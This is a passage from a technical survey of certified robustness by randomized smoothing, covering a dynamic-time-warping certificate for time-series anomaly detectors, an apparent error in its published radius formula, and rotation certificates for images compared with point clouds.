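In *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis*, Franco, Kempkes and colleagues (2024) convert each series into a string of bits that records which short patterns it contains, then flip bits at random. Their quantum algorithm reduces the number of samples to roughly its square root. The guarantee covers changes to the bits, not directly to the series.

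### Dynamic time warping

*Dynamic time warping* (DTW) is a distance that allows for changes of timing. It pairs up the values of two series under three rules:

- The first values form a pair, and so do the last.
- The pairing never goes backwards in time.
- Every value has at least one partner, but it may have several.

The DTW distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over the pairs, using the pairing that makes this sum smallest. If the pulse 0, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0 arrives one step early, it becomes 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, 0. The Euclidean distance between the two series is 8, but the DTW distance is 0 because several zeros in one series can be paired with the same zero in the other. If the pulse arrives one step late in a circular shift, the series ends in 4 instead of 0, and the DTW distance is 4. Most programs only allow pairs of values at most w steps apart.

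*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents the first certificate in DTW distance. It applies to anomaly detectors, which score each window of a series and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The method has four steps.

1. Add Gaussian noise to the window many times, remove some of the noise with a denoiser, and take the median score.
2. Find the Euclidean radius r within which the median stays on the same side of the threshold. This is equivalent to a vote on whether to raise the alarm, so r is the usual σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
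3. Draw the *Keogh envelope* around the series. At each step, its upper edge is the highest value within w steps and its lower edge is the lowest.
4. Use the envelope to convert r into a DTW radius e.

The last step uses a known lower bound on the DTW distance. If matched values can be at most w steps apart, each value of an altered series x′ is matched to a value inside the envelope at that step. The DTW distance is therefore at least the Euclidean length of the parts of x′ outside the envelope. Liu and colleagues define e as the smallest value of this bound among all series more than r away from the original x. Any series with a DTW distance below e from x must then lie within r of x, where the answer is safe.

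Let Δᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the further edge of the envelope at step i, and let

R = √(Δ₁² + … + Δ_T²).

A series that follows the further edge of the envelope at every step is a distance R from x but never leaves the envelope, so its lower bound is 0. If r is less than R, this series is outside the certified ball, so e must be 0. For the pulse with w = 1, the Δᵢ are 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and R is 8.94. With a thousand unanimous votes, r exceeds R only if the noise has σ of at least 3.6, nearly half the height of the peak.

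A better lower bound couldn't remove much of this requirement. The early pulse is at Euclidean distance 8 from the original but at DTW distance 0, so any proof that starts from a Euclidean ball needs r of at least 8 to certify any DTW distance at all.

### An error in the DTW radius

For r above R, Liu and colleagues give the formula

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest Δᵢ. This is larger than their own definition of e allows. Their proof looks for the series outside the ball that sticks out of the envelope as little as possible. It lets the series follow the edge at every step except the one with the widest envelope, and puts all the excess there. Spreading the excess over all the steps, in proportion to their widths, gives a smaller value.

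For two steps with widths of 1 and r = 2, R is 1.41. If all the excess is at one step, the values change by 1 and 1.73, and the series exceeds the widths by 0.73, which matches the formula. Changing both values by 1.41 also gives a total distance of 2, but the series then exceeds the widths by only 0.41 at each step, a total distance of 0.59.

The correct value is

e = r − R.

Moving each value of x′ that lies outside the envelope to the envelope's edge gives a series at most R away from x. By the triangle inequality, x′ is at most R plus its lower bound away from x, so it is inside the ball if the lower bound is less than r − R.

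The error invalidates the guarantee, because the published radius can exceed the true DTW distance to a series on which the detector gives a different answer. Suppose x is the ramp 0, 1, …, 10, with w = 1 and r = 4.74. The published formula gives a DTW radius of 2.53, while the corrected radius is 1.42. Raising the first ten values by 1.5 moves the ramp by a Euclidean distance of 4.743, just outside the Euclidean ball of radius r, but by a DTW distance of at most 2.18. A detector with a flat boundary at a Euclidean distance between 4.74 and 4.743 would satisfy every condition of the theorem and still change its answer on the raised series.

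No one seems to have published a correction, though it would be easy to make and wouldn't require any new network runs. Both formulas are positive exactly when r exceeds R, so the error changes the size of the certified radius but not which windows have a certificate. For a window of 50 steps, the published radius can be up to √50 (about 7) times too large.

The certificate also needs a narrower definition of DTW than the paper gives. The Keogh bound only works if the distance has the same limit w on pairs as the envelope, while the theorem mentions no limit. Liu and colleagues usually set w to 4, so a shift of five steps can fall outside the guarantee even when an unlimited DTW distance would be zero. (Their formal definition also gives every pairing exactly T pairs, which would rule out warping altogether. This is presumably a slip.)

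### What the DTW certificate achieves

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets with σ = 0.5, a thousand noisy copies and windows of 50 steps. The share of windows with a certificate ranged from 11% to nearly 100%, and the average radius, calculated with the published formula, ranged from 0.01 to 0.35.

With these settings, r can't exceed 1.23. For a window with 25 channels, R is below 1.23 only if a typical Δᵢ in each channel is below about 0.035, a fourteenth of the noise. The values in the certified windows must therefore change very little over four steps, and warping has little effect on such windows anyway. The results for different window lengths fit this explanation. On a dataset of server measurements, one detector had certificates for 94% of windows with 10 steps and w = 2, but only 33% with 200 steps and w = 10.

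Some of the published radii don't fit the stated settings. The largest is 2.35, nearly twice the maximum of 1.23 that those settings allow. Certifying it at σ = 0.5 would take about five million noisy copies, all classified the same way, so the experiments must have used different settings or a different calculation.

A high certified share doesn't make a detector useful either. On credit card data, one smoothed detector had certificates for 99.86% of windows but an F1 score of 0.003. (F1 combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

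Liu and colleagues also attacked one of the detectors with changes of up to 1.0 in DTW distance. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, ordinary smoothing | Attack, DTW method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
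| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The largest gain over ordinary smoothing is 18.7 points, on UCR-1. This is a good practical result, and the error in the formula doesn't affect it. But the attacks were much larger than the average certified radius, so the scores are only evidence from the particular attacks tested and don't guarantee robustness.

The gain can't come from the DTW certificate, because the envelope isn't used for prediction, only afterwards to convert one radius into another. The gain probably comes from the median and the denoiser, and ordinary smoothing with both added might do just as well.

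## Image rotation compared with the other cases

All rotations of an image about its centre share one axis, so their angles add, as they do for a point cloud rotating about a fixed line. But the simple radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) doesn't apply, because a program must resample the image onto its pixel grid after every rotation. Image rotation is a useful control case because it differs from the easiest point cloud case in little except the grid.

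### Turning a bar by 30 degrees and back

For example, a 3×3 image might show a vertical bar with brightness 100 on a black background. To rotate it by 30 degrees, a program turns each pixel position in the new grid back by 30 degrees and reads the old image there. That point usually lies between four old pixels. *Bilinear interpolation* takes a weighted average of the four, where each weight is (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance). Positions outside the image count as black.

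| Row | Original | After a turn of 30° | After a further turn of −30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 100, 0 | 40.2, 50.0, 0 | 14.7, 46.7, 20.1 |
| Middle | 0, 100, 0 | 13.4, 100, 13.4 | 15.8, 100, 15.8 |
| Bottom | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 50.0, 40.2 | 20.1, 46.7, 14.7 |

The two angles add up to zero, but the ends of the bar have lost more than half their brightness and all six black pixels have turned grey. If an attacker rotates the image by 30 degrees and the smoothed classifier draws a rotation of −30 degrees, the base classifier receives the last image in the table, but the additive proof requires it to receive the first. Three points stored as coordinates would return to their original positions, apart from a rounding error of about one part in ten million.

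Averaging causes all the damage here, because no part of the bar leaves the grid and the nine numbers would be the same if the image had a wide black margin. Only quarter turns avoid averaging, because they move every pixel of a square image exactly onto another.

Border loss appears if the image instead has a single bright pixel in its top right corner. An anticlockwise turn of 30 degrees pushes about 36% of the brightness off the grid. After the turn back, the corner has a brightness of 22.8, compared with 30.4 if a margin had caught the overflow. Even in a corner, averaging removes far more of the pixel's brightness than the border does.

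Rounding is an even smaller problem. Storing whole numbers after each turn changes no final value in the table by more than 1. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with values between 0 and 1, rounding all 3,072 numbers to 8 bits moves the image by a distance of about 0.06. But later steps can amplify the error. For two gamma corrections in a row, which involve no resampling, Muravev and Petiushko had to allow for a distance of 0.18 or 0.22 on the same dataset, depending on the range of attacks.

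The order of image rotations doesn't matter when they all have the same centre, but it does if the attacker can also shift the image.

### Which causes occur where

The table shows which of these four problems occur in the cases covered so far. The last column shows whether the order would matter even if nothing were resampled, lost or rounded.

| Case | Resampling | Border loss | Rounding | Order matters |
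|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, rotation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stored cloud, fixed axis | No | No | Negligible | No |
| Stored cloud, any axis | No | No | Negligible | Yes |
| New scan of a turned car | Yes, by the sensor | Yes, as hidden surfaces | Negligible | No |
| Recording, volume | No | No | Yes | No |
| Recording, speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Series, circular shift by whole steps | No | No | No | No |
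| Series, delay in a fixed window | Only for part-steps | Yes | Negligible | No |
| Series, warping | Yes | Sometimes | Negligible | Yes |

Two failures fit none of these columns: the formula for straight-sided tapers, and clipping in loud recordings.

A camera that rolls is like the LiDAR sensor in the fourth row. It takes a new picture of the scene instead of interpolating the old one, so the image certificates described below don't cover this kind of rotation.

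Shifting an image by whole pixels requires no resampling, so the only loss is at the border. *TSS* classes these shifts as additive if the program fills the empty strip with a mirror image of the neighboring pixels. This seems wrong, because a row of pixels a, b, c, d becomes b, a, b, c after a shift to the right and a, b, c, b after the shift back, which loses d. The parameters would add if pixels that left on one side came back on the other. Alternatively, a program can test every whole-pixel shift, as *TSS* suggests for images with black padding.

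### Covering the resampling error with noise

One remedy is to measure the error and make the classifier ignore it. Write T_γ for a turn by γ degrees followed by interpolation, and let E be a bound on the distance between turning the image twice and turning it once:

‖T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_(β+γ)(x)‖ ≤ E.

In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev use the same nested vote as for rounded audio. If the inner vote over coordinate noise has a certified radius larger than E, it gives the same answer on both versions of the image, so the outer vote over angles behaves as if the rotations were additive. A circular mask reduces E by removing the corners, where border loss occurs, and a slight blur reduces it further. The mask and blur count as part of the classifier, so they don't affect the proof.

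For CIFAR-10, a bound of E = 0.55 covers nearly all images. With noise of σ = 0.3, about 97% of the noisy copies have to agree at almost every random angle.

This much noise reduces accuracy. Fischer and colleagues also tested a vote over random angles that ignores the resampling error and so gives no proof. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, this vote classified 85% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 26% for the undefended network. The version with a proof certified only 22% of images at 30 degrees, and it classified only 35% correctly before any rotation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two votes used differently trained networks and the attack used angles chosen to fool the undefended network. Still, most of the loss is already present at zero degrees, which suggests that the noise causes it rather than the rotation.

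The method can also start from an image that has already been rotated. The original isn't available in this case, so the method computes a range of possible values for each original pixel and bounds E over all of them. On MNIST handwritten digits attacked with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the smoothed classifier was correct 82% of the time. For 81% of the attacked images, the certificate proved that the original would have received the same label.

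### Testing a grid of angles

In *TSS*, only the attacker rotates the image, because the smoothed classifier adds only coordinate noise. The certificate comes from the grid theorem that Chu and colleagues later applied to point clouds.

For an image, a program has to compute the covering gap. It rotates the image to many angles between each pair of neighbouring test angles and measures how far these copies are from the two tested images. It then adds a margin for the angles it skipped, based on how fast the image can change. Bright pixels far from the centre that cross sharp edges contribute most to this margin. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the program uses 556 test angles with 200 finer steps between neighbours, and computes the gap in less than two seconds per image on average. Only the 556 test angles need votes, each with at most 10,000 noisy copies.

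As in the first method, a mask blacks out everything outside the largest centred circle. This prevents border loss but discards about 21% of a square image.

The grid's covering gap shrinks as the test angles get closer together, which lets the classifier work with less noise. The nested vote lacks this advantage because no amount of computation can make E smaller than the true resampling error, so it always needs enough noise to cover that error.

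### Certified accuracy for image rotation

In later work on image certificates, *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to imitate the rotation and adds noise inside it, where the proof is easier. This extends smoothing to changes with no simple formula, such as zoom blur. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a deterministic verifier that encloses each pixel's brightness between two straight lines over a small range of angles.

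The table gives certified accuracy in percent. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Range | Nested vote | Angle grid (TSS) | GSmooth | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 90 | – | – | 98 |
| MNIST | ±50° | 82 | 97.4 | 95.7 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 37 | 70.6 | 65.6 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 22 | 63.6 | – | – |
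| CIFAR-100 | ±10° | – | 36.7 | 33.2 | – |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | – | – | – | 18 |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 16 | 30.4 | – | – |

The nested vote's 16% on ImageNet holds only against random attacks, because Fischer and colleagues estimated the worst resampling error from ten random angles. Computing the actual worst error was too slow for large images.

The angle grid has the best smoothing results in every row where it appears, and no smoothing result from 2025 or 2026 seems to beat them. Hao and colleagues think *TSS* does better than their method on rotation because it bounds more carefully how fast a rotating image changes. Newer smoothing work has also moved towards other transformations. Korzh and colleagues' method, for instance, covers only composable changes such as contrast and blur.

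The 2026 results come from Super-DeepG. On MNIST, it certified every image that the network classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 74 of 100 images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 65 of them. *TSS* certified 70.6%, but the difference could easily be chance, since with 100 images Super-DeepG's true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 74%. The main improvement is speed. The older verifier DeepG took about 2,390 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while Super-DeepG takes as little as 1.9 seconds for the same certified accuracy, although part of the gain comes from running on a graphics processor.

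On ImageNet, smoothing provides a proof but hardly any extra robustness. Under the strongest attacks tested in *TSS*, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, the smoothed classifier was right on 37.8% of images and an undefended network on 37.0%. Without an attack, the undefended network was right on 74.4%. On CIFAR-10, for the same range of rotations, smoothing and its training raised accuracy under attack from 21.4% to 69.4%.

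### The same grid for two different reasons

Chu and colleagues use the grid theorem from *TSS* for rotations of a point cloud about any axis, although rotating a point cloud involves no resampling. Images need the grid because resampling makes two successive rotations differ from a single rotation by the sum of their angles. Two rotations of a point cloud are exactly equivalent to one rotation, but their angles don't add when the axes differ. A vote over random angles fails in both cases. Coordinate noise with a grid works in both because the proof doesn't combine the attacker's rotation with a random one.

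The two grids differ most in how a program computes the covering gap. Rotating a point cloud by an angle θ moves the points by at most θ‖x‖, whatever the starting angle or the object's shape, so one formula works for the entire grid.

No such formula works for images, because the amount of change depends on the image. A plain grey disc hardly changes at any angle, while a fine pattern of stripes changes almost completely after a small rotation. The starting angle also matters, because interpolation blurs the image by different amounts at different angles. In the 3×3 example, the first rotation reduces the image's norm from 173 to 136, whereas rotating a point cloud leaves its norm unchanged. A program therefore has to bound the gap separately for each image and each interval between test angles.

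The same difference affects deterministic verifiers. A rotating point moves along a circle, so its coordinates change smoothly and 3DCertify can enclose them using a short Taylor expansion. A pixel's brightness has a kink each time its source position crosses from one group of four pixels to the next. For a CIFAR-10 pixel 15 pixels from the centre, a 10-degree rotation moves the source position by about 2.6 pixels. Super-DeepG therefore samples the brightness at several angles, fits lines to the samples and adds a safety margin.

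Image rotation needs a smaller grid than 3D rotation about an arbitrary axis, because it has one parameter instead of three.

Exact composition also gives point clouds a stronger guarantee, which the published comparisons don't mention. Suppose an attacker rotates a cloud by less than 10 degrees about an unknown axis before a system receives it. The reverse rotation is also smaller than 10 degrees and restores the original exactly, so a 10-degree grid certificate computed around the received cloud also covers the original. Rotating an image back doesn't restore the original, so a *TSS* certificate has to be computed around the unrotated image. Fischer and colleagues point out this limit for image methods of this kind. The grid for straight-sided tapers has the same limit, because no taper exactly undoes another.

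### Why the accuracies don't measure the cost of the grid

Chu and colleagues certified 69.2% of ModelNet40 objects for rotations of up to 10 degrees about any axis, and *TSS* certified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations up to the same angle. These similar figures don't show that non-commuting rotations and resampling lower certified accuracy by about the same amount, because the experiments used different models and data. One used a PointNet on 64 points and 40 object classes, and the other used a deep image network on small photographs in 10 classes. The inputs also have different sizes and units, so the same σ means something different in each. Either figure could change by many points with a better network, even if the grid stayed the same.

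Comparisons within one dataset are more informative but still mix several effects. On ModelNet40, certified accuracy is lower for rotation about any axis than about a fixed axis. This may be because the results for any axis use a grid, because they cover far more rotations, or because the base classifiers were trained differently.

A fairer test would certify fixed-axis rotation of the same clouds twice, once with random angles and once with coordinate noise and a grid. Each base classifier would need training on its own kind of noise, but the objects, network design and range of attacks would be the same. For 64 points and turns of up to 20 degrees, 19 test angles would keep the gap below 0.155, the value in the earlier example for rotation about any axis. With 10,000 noisy copies per angle, each object would require 190,000 network runs. No one seems to have published this comparison. An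 equivalent test isn't possible for images, because resampling rules out the simple certificate that the grid would be compared with.
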